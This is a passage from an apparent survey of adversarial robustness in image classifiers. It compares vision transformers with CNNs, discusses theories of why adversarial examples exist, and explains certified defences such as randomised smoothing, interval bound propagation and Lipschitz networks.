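| ViT-H/14 | Over a billion web pictures added, longest | 83.3% | 68.2% |

Large models evidently need large datasets before their size helps much. On ImageNet alone, the larger ViT-H scored only 0.2 points higher than ViT-L. With the larger ImageNet and longer training, ViT-H scored 60.5%, 2.2 points above ViT-L.

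AdvXL also compares ViTs with ConvNeXt, a modern CNN. When trained on ImageNet alone, ConvNeXt-B scored 54.2% under PGD and ViT-B/16 scored 52.5%. With larger models and 400 million web pictures added, the order reversed, with ViT-L/16 scoring 62.2% and ConvNeXt-L 58.5%. But the researchers had tuned their recipe on a ViT, and ViT-L has about 300 million weights to ConvNeXt-L's 198 million, so the second result favours the ViT for reasons other than its design.

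Wu and colleagues returned to the small datasets with ViTs. They cut each 32×32 picture into 256 patches of 2×2 pixels and trained on the same 50 million generated pictures as the 2023 record CNN. After 2,000 epochs, their smaller ViT scored 71.31%, against 70.69% for the CNN. The test set has 10,000 pictures, which gives each score a sampling error of about 0.45 points, so the two are roughly level. The ViT used a third of the weights and a little over half the computation per picture, and its clean accuracy was about a point higher than the CNN's.

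Some settings differed, including the optimiser. The ViT trained badly with the standard one, so it used a newer one, Lion. Wu and colleagues tested whether Lion alone would also help CNNs, but it raised a smaller WideResNet's score only from 67.31% to 67.42%. After 10,000 epochs each, the larger ViT leads Bartoldson and colleagues' CNN by 1.26 points. This is fairly good evidence that ViTs can at least match CNNs here once they have enough images. It isn't evidence that self-attention itself resists attacks, because neither comparison used the same full training recipe for both models, which Bai and colleagues had tried to do in 2021.

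### The cost in clean accuracy

Robust models are less accurate than ordinary models on unaltered images, and leaderboards make the size of this gap easy to overlook. Bunzel compared 186 RobustBench entries with ordinary models. He found figures for the same architecture for all 30 ImageNet entries, and the robust models were on average 8.5 percentage points less accurate. The average gap was 7.9 points for the 41 same-architecture matches on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, and 14 points for the ten on CIFAR-100. These gaps are approximate because the ordinary models' scores come from different papers and training recipes.

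The loss of clean accuracy from adversarial training has been shrinking. The average clean accuracy of robust ImageNet models rose from 62.56% for those published in 2019 to 77.35% for those published in 2024. A theorem discussed in the next section shows that some loss is unavoidable in a simplified setting, but it doesn't determine the size of the loss on real photographs.

MixedNUTS can also recover some of the clean accuracy lost in adversarial training, by combining the outputs of a robust network and an ordinary, more accurate one. On CIFAR-100, its clean accuracy is 83.08%, compared with 75.22% for the leaderboard's top model, and its robust accuracy is 41.80%, compared with 42.66%. However, it uses extra data and has to run both networks.

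### Other norms, larger budgets and other attacks

Each leaderboard measures robustness at one budget in one norm. Wang, Li and colleagues tested ImageNet models that had trained only against ℓ∞ attacks, using an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255, an ℓ2 budget of 2 and an ℓ1 budget of 75. (The ℓ1 norm adds up the sizes of all the changes.)

| Model | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-B | 55.8% | 44.7% | 21.2% |
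| Swin-B | 56.2% | 47.9% | 23.9% |
| ConvNeXt-L with extra early convolutions, 224×224 | 57.7% | 47.0% | 22.2% |
| The same model, tested at 320×320 | 59.4% | 56.2% | 33.8% |
| AdvXL ViT-g/14 | 71.0% | 70.4% | 46.7% |

Most of these models lose more than half their robust accuracy when the attacker switches from ℓ∞ to ℓ1. AdvXL keeps much more of its accuracy. Wang, Li and colleagues attribute this to scale, but resolution may explain part of it. If an attacker spreads an ℓ2 budget of 2 evenly over a 224×224 picture, each value changes by about 1.3 out of 255. At 320×320 there are twice as many values, and each changes by only 0.9. The ConvNeXt-L rows show how much a larger picture can help with no further training, and AdvXL finished its training at 336×336.

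A score at 8/255 does not show how quickly accuracy falls at 12/255 or 16/255, so two models with the same leaderboard rank could differ widely at those larger perturbations. Attacks that are not bounded by a norm, such as rotating the image, need separate tests. RobustBench has a separate ranking for common corruptions such as noise and blur, but these are not chosen to fool a particular model, so they are not a substitute for testing unfamiliar attacks.

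## Theories of why adversarial examples exist

Adversarial training removes some adversarial examples, but that doesn't explain why ordinary training leaves so many. Different researchers have attributed them to the shape of the function a network learns, the geometry of high-dimensional space, the training data, and the way networks store what they learn.

### Rare pockets

Szegedy and colleagues suggested in 2013 that adversarial examples lie in tiny pockets scattered among ordinary pictures, much as the rational numbers lie among the reals. A test picture would almost never fall into a pocket by chance, but every picture would have one nearby. That would explain why networks tolerate random noise but fail against a deliberate search. Early on, researchers also attributed adversarial examples to overfitting and the extreme nonlinearity of deep networks.

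If this were right, an attacker would have to choose perturbations very precisely, and two networks trained on different data would have different pockets. Neither prediction fits the evidence well. Goodfellow and colleagues moved an MNIST digit along a straight line in the FGSM direction and found that the wrong label persisted over a long, unbroken stretch. Adversarial examples also transfer between networks trained on different data, which often give them the same wrong label. An ensemble of twelve networks misclassified 91.1% of the examples made against it at ε = 0.25, and 87.9% even when the attack targeted only one member, although averaging over many networks should cancel out their individual quirks.

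### Too linear, not too nonlinear

Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that deep networks are vulnerable because they are too linear, which lets many tiny changes to the input add up to a large change in the score. These networks are built mostly from linear or nearly linear pieces, which are easier to train. On this view, the direction of a change matters more than the exact point it reaches, so FGSM's single step should often work. Different networks should also make similar mistakes, because each resembles a linear classifier trained on the same data.

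To test the last prediction, Goodfellow and colleagues made adversarial digits against a maxout network and gave them to two simpler models, a linear model and a radial basis function (RBF) network, which responds strongly only to inputs close to points it has stored. On digits that the maxout network and the simpler model both got wrong, the linear model chose the maxout network's label 84.6% of the time and the RBF network 54.3%. This difference supports the theory, although 54.3% is far above chance. Goodfellow and colleagues suggest that the RBF network also behaves partly like a linear model.

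The RBF network misclassified 55.4% of adversarial digits made with FGSM, but its average confidence in these mistakes was only 1.2%, while the maxout network made its mistakes with confidence close to 100%. However, RBF networks generalise poorly, and attempts to build deep ones that resisted attack had high training error.

Cubuk, Zoph and colleagues (2017), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial Examples*, confirmed that a linear approximation works well for very small budgets. On MNIST it accurately predicted the smallest change that would fool a network, provided that change was small. They also measured how much accuracy a model loses as ε grows, and found that the loss follows

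A·ε^B, with B between 0.9 and 1.3 for FGSM and PGD.

This held for linear models, deep CNNs and even a network that had memorised randomly shuffled labels. The proposed explanation is that an attack succeeds once it closes the gap between the two highest logits. Some pictures always have a gap close to zero. If the gaps near zero are evenly spread, doubling a small ε doubles the number of pictures whose gap the attack can close, which gives B = 1.

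Cubuk and colleagues infer that neither depth nor high dimension is responsible for adversarial examples. The evidence does not fully support this, because models can share the exponent B and still differ greatly in A, which determines how many images a given perturbation budget affects.

Linearity also does not fully explain adversarial examples. Enlarging a picture gives the attacker more values to change, but it can also give the classifier more evidence for the right answer. Adversarially trained networks use the same nearly linear pieces as ordinary ones but resist attack much better. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar et al., 2019) adds that some adversarial examples violate local linearity, and that less linear classifiers have not proved more robust. A full explanation also has to show why training produces weights that an attacker can exploit.

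### The geometry of high-dimensional space

Some theorists argue that for certain kinds of data, no classifier can be both accurate and robust. Their argument relies on concentration of measure, the tendency of random points in high-dimensional space to lie close to the boundary of any sizeable region.

If pictures were lists of 150,528 independent Gaussian values with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, a typical picture would have an ℓ2 length of about 388. For any classifier that gets 1% of these pictures wrong, the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, a theorem in probability, implies that at least half of all pictures lie within a distance of 2.33 from a misclassified one. This is 0.6% of a typical picture's length. Reducing the error rate to one in a million could at best double that distance, to about 4.75.

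Real photographs are not distributed like Gaussian noise, so these figures do not apply to them. Ilyas and colleagues accept that such fundamental barriers may exist, but argue that they cannot fully explain what happens in practice, because researchers have trained reasonably robust classifiers on standard datasets. A barrier that applied to every classifier at a budget of 8/255 would also apply to people. Concentration of measure may limit the best achievable accuracy under attack, but it does not explain why ordinary networks are so much less robust than adversarially trained ones.

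### Weak evidence that an attacker can reverse

Ilyas and colleagues look for the cause in the training data. They define a feature as any function f that turns a picture into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if

E[y·f(x)] > 0,

which means that it tends to agree with the label. It is robustly useful if the average stays positive even after an attacker has changed each picture as harmfully as the budget allows:

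E[min over δ of y·f(x + δ)] > 0.

A non-robust feature is useful for classifying ordinary pictures, but an attacker can make it indicate the wrong class. Ordinary training doesn't distinguish between robust and non-robust features, since using either lowers the loss.

In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) studied a simple case in which each input has one strong feature and many weak ones. The strong feature equals the label y with probability 95% and −y otherwise. Each weak feature is drawn from a Gaussian with a small mean of the same sign as y. For example, there might be 10,000 weak features, each with mean 0.02y and variance 1.

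The sign of a single weak feature matches the label only 50.8% of the time, barely better than chance. But the average of all 10,000 weak features has mean 0.02y and standard deviation 1/√10,000 = 0.01. Its mean is two standard deviations on the correct side of zero, so its sign matches the label 97.7% of the time, more often than the strong feature's does.

If an attacker shifts every feature by 0.04 against the label, the average moves from 0.02y to −0.02y and its accuracy falls to 2.3%. The shift is only a twenty-fifth of each weak feature's standard deviation. It changes the strong feature from 1 to 0.96 or from −1 to −0.96, which leaves the sign unchanged, so that feature is still right 95% of the time.

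### Training on pictures with the wrong labels

Ilyas and colleagues tested whether real pictures contain such features:

1. Train an ordinary network, a CNN called ResNet-50, on CIFAR-10.
2. For each training picture, choose a target class. In one version the choice is random. In the other it is always the next class in the list, so every cat gets the target "deer".
3. Perturb the picture towards the target class with 100 steps of PGD and an ℓ2 budget of 0.5. To a person the cat looks unchanged.
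4. Relabel the picture with the target class.
5. Train a new network on these pictures, which to a person now appear mislabelled.
6. Test the new network on ordinary, unaltered pictures with their correct labels.

They repeated this on Restricted ImageNet, which groups some of ImageNet's classes into nine broad ones such as "dog" and "bird". The test accuracies were:

| Training pictures | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
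|---|---|---|
| Original pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed towards a random class | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed towards the next class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. The next-class version is more striking because every image that looks like a cat in its training data is labelled "deer". A network that relied on what people see would call the test cats deer and score close to zero. The actual network scored 43.7%, so it must have learned something from the perturbations that also distinguishes real deer.

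In a second experiment, Ilyas and colleagues did the reverse and built a training set that kept mainly the features a robust network uses. For each training picture, they altered an unrelated picture until the two produced matching internal features in an adversarially trained network. Ordinary training on the new pictures gave 85.4% clean accuracy and 48.2% robust accuracy at an ℓ2 budget of 0.25, compared with 4.5% robust accuracy for ordinary training on the original pictures. When an ordinary network guided the construction instead, robust accuracy was 0.8%. Changing the data alone can thus make ordinary training much more robust, though adversarial training on the original pictures still reached 82.5% robust accuracy.

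The theory also explains transfer, since networks trained on similar data should learn similar fragile features. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on the next-class pictures made with ResNet-50. ResNet-50's adversarial examples most often fooled the architectures that had learned most from these pictures.

### The published discussion

The online journal *Distill* published several comments on this work in 2019, with replies. In one, *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) asked whether the perturbations might also contain faint traces of robust features. He trained a linear classifier on the random-class data using only ten features from a robust linear model. It scored 23.5% on ordinary CIFAR-10 images, so robust features may account for a substantial part of the 63.3% total accuracy. Goh compares his score with a total of 88%, which appears to be the Restricted ImageNet figure,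 so the leak could matter more than his comparison suggests.

Goh's classifier scored 6.81% on the next-class data, below chance, so he found no sign of a leak there. Ilyas and colleagues replied that the concern was valid and was one reason they included the next-class version. In that version the robust features point to the wrong answer, and a small perturbation can't reverse them.

Preetum Nakkiran, another commentator, constructed adversarial examples that did not transfer to other networks and from which a new network could not learn to classify ordinary pictures. Ilyas and colleagues accept that these examples do not use non-robust features. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such cases "adversarial bugs" and treats them as blind spots specific to one set of weights. The title of Ilyas and colleagues' paper, *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*,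 is therefore too sweeping, but the paper's experiments are still good evidence that many adversarial examples use predictive patterns.

In the philosophical study *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, Buckner (2020) reports that the *Distill* commentators largely replicated and extended the findings. He asks whether the fragile features are real properties of objects or artefacts, like a lens flare in a photograph. Test-set accuracy does not settle this, because artefacts can also help with prediction.

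### Does robustness have to cost accuracy?

Tsipras and colleagues used their simple case to prove a trade-off. Let p be the probability that the strong feature is right, and let the attacker shift each feature by at least twice the weak features' mean. Any classifier with clean accuracy of at least 1 − δ (here δ is an error rate) then has robust accuracy of at most

δ·p/(1 − p).

With p = 0.95, the limit is 19δ. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy can have at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% can have at most 76%.

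This happens because the attack makes the weak features look exactly like those of the other class. The strong feature is wrong on 5% of clean inputs, so a classifier with 1% error must get at least four fifths of these right by following the weak features against the strong one. Under attack, the features conflict in the same way on 95% of inputs, but the strong feature is now right. Because these inputs look the same as the clean ones with conflicting features, the classifier still follows the weak features at least four fifths of the time and is wrong. At most a fifth of the 95% can be classified correctly, which is 19% of all inputs.

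More data wouldn't help, because the theorem applies even to a classifier that knows the exact distribution. In the example with 10,000 weak features, the most accurate classifier uses both the strong feature and the weak ones, and is right 99.2% of the time. The attack reduces its accuracy to 9.8%. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is right 95% of the time, with or without the attack.

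*A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) measured the distances between pictures of different classes in four image datasets and found them much larger than the usual perturbation budgets. The paper proves that if every two pictures from different classes are at least 2r apart, an accurate classifier exists that no change smaller than r can fool. Such a classifier gives each altered picture the label of the nearest class. On this view, the loss of clean accuracy in robust models comes from training methods rather than from the pictures.

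This reply is weaker than it looks because the proof requires the whole distribution of pictures to be separated, and the measurements cover only the pictures in the datasets. Random points in high-dimensional space are nearly always far apart, even when their classes overlap. Two inputs from the example above will almost certainly differ by more than 2 in at least one of their 10,000 weak features, while the attacker needs a shift of only 0.04. A dataset drawn from that distribution would look well separated, and the trade-off would still hold. The measurements therefore show that the theorem may not apply to photographs, but they don't rule out that it does.

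Fragile features don't always force a trade-off between accuracy and robustness. Ilyas and colleagues describe a case where a perfectly accurate and robust classifier exists, but ordinary training finds an accurate but fragile one instead.

The amount of data can also limit robustness. In one theoretical model that Ilyas and colleagues discuss, a single example is enough to learn an accurate classifier, while the number needed for a robust one grows with the square root of the input's dimension. They think this follows naturally from their theory, because a network that has to ignore fragile features gets less information from each picture. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) likewise argues that the difficulty lies in learning robust classifiers that generalise, and stresses the amount of training data. This fits the large gains from extra and generated pictures on CIFAR-10.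 Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training can raise clean accuracy when there are few training examples, particularly on MNIST, but lowers it when there are many.

### Superposition

A network may also be vulnerable because of how it stores features. Here a "feature" is a direction in the space of a layer's values, such as a direction that represents fur. A layer with 500 values has room for only 500 directions at right angles to one another. To represent more features than that, it has to use directions that overlap, which researchers call superposition. Activating one feature then slightly activates the features that overlap with it, which is called interference.

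Overlap between features does little harm on ordinary pictures because few features are active at once, but an attacker can activate many together. If 100 features each overlap with "truck" by 0.05 and the attacker raises each by 0.1, each adds only 0.005 to the reading for "truck", but together they add 0.5.

*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) found that in very small networks, vulnerability to adversarial examples closely tracks the number of features stored per dimension. It leaves open how much superposition matters in practice. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) suggests that superposition may be the primary cause of adversarial examples.

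Gorton and Lewis trained 30 small networks to compress 100 features into 20 values and then reconstruct them, varying how often each feature was active. Networks stored more features in superposition when each feature was active less often. Vulnerability to adversarial examples generally rose with superposition, though it dipped when features formed opposite pairs. Adversarial training reduced superposition. In a comparison of two networks, the ordinary one had about twice as much interference as the robust one.

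Nobody can yet measure or control superposition directly in larger networks, so Gorton and Lewis used sparse autoencoders, which try to rebuild a layer's values from a small number of features at a time. The autoencoders worked better on adversarially trained versions of ResNet18, a CNN, than on an ordinary one, which suggests that the adversarially trained versions have less superposition. PGD examples also activated 2.8 times as many features as clean pictures in the last stage of the network.

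The first of these results has another possible explanation. Adversarial training may make a network drop fragile features, as Ilyas and colleagues would expect, leaving it with fewer features to store. Superposition would then fall even if superposition had not caused the vulnerability.

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, used the theory to predict specific attacks. In a small linear network, they used the overlaps between class directions to calculate which input change would do the most damage. PGD found nearly the same change, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 (1 would be identical in direction). Attacks transferred 98% of the time between networks whose training data had forced them into nearly the same arrangement of directions, but only 5% of the time when the arrangements were unrelated.

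They then trained ViTs on photographs and narrowed the layer just before the class scores. For each successful attack, they compared its effect on the other classes' scores with the effect predicted from the overlaps. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, the correlation was 0.89 when the layer had two values and 0.16 when it had ten. On CIFAR-100, it fell from 0.61 to 0.34 as the layer grew from 20 values to 100. Strong weight decay had a similar effect to narrowing the layer, even in a ViT where the layer had 384 values.

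These results show that attacks exploit superposition when a network is tightly compressed. However, the two-value ViT had only 58.7% clean accuracy, so it is hardly typical. The low correlation in the wider ViT suggests that overlaps in the last layer explain little about attacks on it, although earlier layers could still contain superposition. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is enough to cause vulnerability, but not that it is necessary.

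### Benign overfitting in adversarially trained ViTs

Overfitting is benign when a model fits its training data almost perfectly and still does well on new data. Robust overfitting on CIFAR-10 is usually harmful. Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers*, worked out when such overfitting would be benign in a very simple ViT.

Their model has one self-attention layer followed by a fixed linear layer. Each input consists of M image patches. One contains a signal that determines the class, and the rest contain only Gaussian noise. The attacker can move every image patch by an ℓ2 distance of up to τ. The signal-to-noise ratio is

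SNR = ‖μ‖ / (σ√d),

where ‖μ‖ is the length of the signal, σ the standard deviation of the noise, and d the number of values in an image patch. With N training examples, the theory distinguishes three ranges of τ:

- If τ is small, at most about ‖μ‖ divided by the logarithm of the attention layer's width, attention learns to pick out the signal. Overfitting is benign if N·SNR² is above some constant.
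- If τ is larger but still below the length of the signal, attention stays almost uniform and the ViT behaves like a linear model. Overfitting can still be benign, but this takes M times as many training steps and a higher N·SNR².
- If τ is at least ‖μ‖, every classifier gets at least 25% of attacked inputs wrong.

Halving the SNR therefore requires four times as many examples to keep N·SNR² the same. In the two benign cases, the robust test error is at most

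exp( −C·d·SNR²·(1 − τ/‖μ‖)² ),

where C is a constant. The theorem also assumes a very large d and small random starting weights.

Experiments on artificial data showed all three patterns. At τ/‖μ‖ = 0.02, attention focused on the signal. At 0.1, attention stayed spread out, but the training loss still approached zero. At 0.5, training failed.

Zhang and colleagues also used a real ViT-Base, but froze all its weights except the query, key and value matrices in the last attention layer. They trained it on noisy versions of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet. Clean and robust accuracy both rose with more examples and less noise, which agrees with the theory, but almost any theory of learning would predict the same. The study's setup also differs from practice, because adversarially training a whole ViT changes every layer, and a photograph rarely has its signal in one image patch and pure noise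 in the others. The work doesn't compare ViTs with CNNs under equal conditions, so it doesn't show which resists attacks better.

### Which explanations are rivals?

The linearity and pocket theories make opposite predictions about where adversarial examples lie, and the evidence favours linearity. Overfitting and fragile features are rival explanations for any one example, but each can be right about different examples. This would explain why the mislabelled-picture experiments reveal patterns that generalise and Nakkiran's examples reveal no such patterns.

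Linearity, high dimension and fragile features are compatible explanations, and the Tsipras example contains all three. Its averaging classifier is linear, and with more dimensions it can rely on weaker evidence. With a million weak features, a mean of 0.002 is enough for the same 97.7% accuracy, and the attacker needs to shift each feature by 0.004 instead of 0.04. Linearity explains how these small shifts add up, and fragile features explain why training gives weight to such weak evidence.

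All of this is compatible with superposition being one cause of adversarial examples, but the claim that it is the main cause competes with the theory that the fault lies in the data. Superposition can't be necessary in general, because the averaging classifier is vulnerable without storing overlapping features. To distinguish between the two theories on photographs, researchers would have to remove superposition from a network without changing its training data, then see whether the network still used fragile features.

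Stevinson and colleagues removed the overlaps only in their artificial task, by giving the network as many internal dimensions as classes. They then found no adversarial examples in 1,000 attempts. But that task has no fragile features, so without the overlaps, any change large enough to alter the network's answer also alters the correct answer.

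## Certified defences: what can be proved about a model

A certificate proves that no change to an input within a given radius can alter the model's answer. A failed attack doesn't prove this, because it may have missed an adversarial example. Each certificate covers only one input and one norm, so every new image needs its own.

*Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) stresses that a certificate proves that a model's answer is stable, not that it is correct. If a model labels a cat "truck" with a certified radius of 0.5, it also labels every picture within 0.5 of that one "truck". Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test pictures that the model classifies correctly and with a certified radius of at least ε. If a model has 40% certified accuracy and 55% accuracy under attack, its robust accuracy is between 40% and 55%.

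Certified accuracy means little without clean accuracy. *Revisiting Certified Defense with Differential Privacy on Vision Transformers* (2026) points out that a classifier that always gives the same answer is certified at any radius for every picture. On CIFAR-10, its certified accuracy would be 10% at every ε.

Exact methods take too long on large networks. Practical ones are conservative, so they fail to certify some pictures that are in fact safe.

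### Randomised smoothing

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, turn any classifier f into a "smoothed" one, whose answer is the class that f gives most often when the picture has random noise on it. To certify a picture, they:

1. Make 100 copies, add fresh Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every colour value, and run f on each copy. The most common answer becomes the candidate class.
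2. Run f on another 100,000 noisy copies and count how often it gives the candidate class.
3. Use this count to compute a lower bound p on the candidate's true probability, with 99.9% confidence.
4. If p is above one half, return the candidate and the ℓ2 radius R = σ·Φ⁻¹(p). Otherwise, abstain.

Φ⁻¹(p) is the value below which a share p of a standard normal distribution lies. For p = 0.99 it is 2.33, so the radius is about 0.58 when σ = 0.25.

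The formula comes from a worst case. Adding δ to the picture shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies by δ. This does the most harm if f has a flat class boundary at right angles to δ, in which case the candidate's probability falls from p to

Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ ).

In the example, a change of length 0.25 could lower the probability from 99% to 91% at worst. A change of length 0.58 could lower it to 50%, and then another class might win. The proof uses nothing about f except p, so it applies equally to a CNN and a ViT. Cohen and colleagues also proved that no larger radius can be guaranteed without knowing more about f.

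The noise is much larger than the changes it protects against. On a 224×224 colour picture, noise with σ = 0.25 has a typical ℓ2 length of 97. Ordinary classifiers do badly on pictures this noisy, so Cohen and colleagues trained theirs on noisy pictures. On ImageNet it had 49% certified accuracy at radius 0.5 and 67% clean accuracy. More noise allows larger radii but hides more of the picture. With σ = 1, certified accuracy was 12% at radius 3 and clean accuracy fell to 44%.

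The number of noisy copies also limits the radius. Even if f gives the same answer on all n copies, its true probability of giving that answer may be slightly below 1. The best lower bound at 99.9% confidence is 0.001^(1/n), which for σ = 0.25 gives:

| Noisy copies | Highest possible p | Largest possible radius |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.933 | 0.38 |
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 0.62 |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 0.80 |
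| 100,000 | 0.999931 | 0.95 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.9999931 | 1.09 |

In Cohen and colleagues' tests, certifying one ImageNet image with 100,000 noisy copies took 110 seconds. Classifying it without a certificate took 0.15 seconds, because that needs only about 100 copies.

### What an ℓ2 radius is worth against ℓ∞ attacks

An attacker with the usual ImageNet budget of 4/255 in the ℓ∞ norm can change all 150,528 values of an image by that much. The change then has an ℓ2 length of √150,528 × 4/255, or about 6.1, which is more than ten times the certified radius of 0.58. The certificate therefore doesn't cover this attack, though the attack may still fail.

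In an image with 150,528 values, an ℓ2 radius of 0.58 covers every change within an ℓ∞ budget of up to 0.58/√150,528, or 0.38 of one step out of 255. An ordinary image file can't record so small a change. On CIFAR-10, whose images have only 3,072 values, the same radius covers 2.7 steps. Despite this loss, *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) attributes state-of-the-art ℓ∞ certificates to the conversion from ℓ2.

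### Removing the noise before classifying

Denoised smoothing avoids training a classifier on noisy pictures by putting a denoiser in front of an ordinary classifier and treating the two together as f. In *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) combined a published diffusion model with BEiT, a large ViT, without retraining either. They reached 71.1% certified accuracy on ImageNet at radius 0.5, 14 percentage points above the previous best.

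The defence runs the diffusion model for a single step instead of the usual many. The full process produced sharper images, but it added details that weren't in the original, and the classifier often got these images wrong.

The smoothed model was less accurate on clean pictures than BEiT alone, which scores 88.6%. Its accuracy on them was 82.8% with σ = 0.25, 77.1% with σ = 0.5 and 60.0% with σ = 1. The method also did poorly at large radii. At radius 3, its certified accuracy was 13.1%, compared with 23.4% for the best earlier method. Carlini and colleagues suspect that the diffusion model tends to fill in features of the wrong class when the picture is very noisy.

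Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025) addressed these denoising errors in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*. For each training picture, they searched for the noise that the denoiser would misjudge most harmfully, then fine-tuned the classifier on the result. They report 74% certified accuracy on ImageNet at radius 0.5 and 64% at radius 1, compared with 68% and 59% for fine-tuning on random noise. However, they certified only 100 ImageNet pictures, so the differences are only six and five pictures.

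Certified and clean accuracy can also move in opposite directions. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) found that combining five votes instead of using a single vote raised certified accuracy but lowered clean accuracy. Voting makes the most common answer more common, which raises p on easy pictures but doesn't help on pictures where the most common answer is wrong.

### Bound propagation

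Bound propagation needs no random samples and suits the ℓ∞ norm. Its simplest form, interval bound propagation (IBP), starts with the range from x − ε to x + ε for every pixel value and computes the range that each later value in the network could take. If the ranges entering a linear layer have centres μ and half-widths r, the ranges leaving it have

μ′ = Wμ + b and r′ = |W|·r,

where W holds the layer's weights, b is a constant, and |W| is W with all minus signs dropped. For an activation function that never decreases, such as ReLU (which replaces negative values with zero), IBP applies the function to both ends of the range. The model has a certificate if the correct class's lowest possible logit is above every other class's highest. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) describes a version that bounds the differences between logits directly.

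These ranges are often much too wide. Suppose two values in a layer both equal the same pixel value, which the attacker can move by 0.03 either way, and the next layer subtracts one from the other. The true result is always 0, but IBP treats the two values as independent and gives a range from −0.06 to 0.06. These errors build up from layer to layer, so IBP rarely gives a useful certificate for an ordinary deep network.

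Researchers therefore train networks to have narrow ranges by minimising the loss at the worst end of each. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) reports that all recent state-of-the-art methods for certified training are based on IBP. But training for narrow ranges favours small weights, which limit what the network can learn. In 2019, Cohen and colleagues noted that no such layer-by-layer method had worked on ImageNet.

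### Lipschitz networks

A network has Lipschitz constant L if changing its input by a distance d never changes its list of logits by more than L·d. In the worst case for ℓ2, the change lowers the top logit and raises the runner-up by equal amounts, which closes the gap between them by √2·L·d. The certified radius is therefore

R = (top logit − runner-up) / (√2·L).

With L = 1 and logits of 3.1 and 2.3, the radius is 0.57. Computing it takes one run of the network, with no chance of error from sampling.

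Finding a small L is difficult. Multiplying the constants of all the layers gives a valid bound, but if each of 50 layers can at most double a change, the product is about 10¹⁵ and the radius is practically zero. Designers therefore give every layer a constant of 1, usually with orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect a vector without changing its length. They also choose a loss that rewards large gaps between logits, because otherwise the certified radii would be valid but tiny.

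Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, scaled this approach up to two billion weights. On CIFAR-10, a smaller version trained with extra generated pictures has 92.7% clean accuracy, and its certified accuracy is 81.7% at radius 0.14 and 55.8% at radius 0.42. On ImageNet, the largest version has 41.2% certified accuracy at radius 0.14 and 57.0% clean accuracy. A separate model trained for radius 1 does much worse than smoothing:

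| ImageNet method | Certified at 0.5 (clean) | Certified at 1.0 (clean) |
|---|---|---|
| Smoothing, Cohen and colleagues | 49% (67%) | 37% (57%) |
| Diffusion-denoised, Carlini and colleagues | 71.1% (82.8%) | 54.3% (77.1%) |
| Diffusion-denoised, Hedayatnia and colleagues | 74% (79%) | 64% (79%) |
| Lipschitz network, Hu and colleagues | not reported | 22.4% (41.0%) |

The two diffusion-based methods also benefit from classifiers trained on data beyond ImageNet. Hu and colleagues object that a certificate from smoothing can be false, typically with a probability of up to 0.1%, and that smoothing takes so much computation that most tests have used 1,000 pictures or fewer. A user who needs absolute certainty may therefore prefer a Lipschitz network, but this currently means accepting much lower accuracy on large pictures.

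Lipschitz methods also don't suit ViTs. Self-attention multiplies queries by keys, and both depend on the input, so its sensitivity grows without limit as its inputs grow. Researchers have built modified versions with a finite Lipschitz constant, but Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified this way at radii comparable to those of convolutional models. LipNeXt moves some features to neighbouring positions in the image instead of using attention or convolution.

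### Certified accuracy of ViTs and CNNs

Smoothing works on any classifier, so researchers can use it to compare ViTs with CNNs. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers* (Shao, Shi and colleagues, 2021) applies denoised smoothing with σ = 0.25 to published ImageNet models, training a separate denoiser for each classifier. The table gives certified accuracy at three radii.

| Model | Type | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
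|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S/16 | ViT | 59.4% | 39.7% | 20.4% |
| DeiT-S/16 | ViT trained on ImageNet alone | 63.5% | 44.8% | 26.0% |
| T2T-ViT-14 | ViT that first merges neighbouring image patches | 40.4% | 30.4% | 18.2% |
| ConvNeXt-S | Modern CNN | 51.6% | 34.8% | 18.8% |
| ResNet50 | Older CNN | 45.8% | 26.8% | 12.7% |

At radius 0.9 every model scores exactly zero, probably because of the limited number of noisy copies.

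Shao and colleagues conclude that pure ViTs have better certified robustness than CNNs. Extra training data can't be the whole reason, since DeiT-S/16 did better than ViT-S/16 without it. But they also note that a denoiser was harder to train for the ResNet than for ViT-S/16. With the denoiser, ViT-S/16 classified 64.84% of noisy images correctly and the ResNet 47.78%. The ViT therefore led by 17 points without any adversarial perturbation, and by 13 points at radius 0.5.

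The certificates are valid for each denoiser and classifier as a pair, but they don't isolate the effect of the classifier's architecture. At radius 0.5, ViT-S/16 keeps 61% of its accuracy on noisy pictures and ResNet50 keeps 56%, a much smaller difference. A better denoiser for the ResNet might have closed most of the gap.

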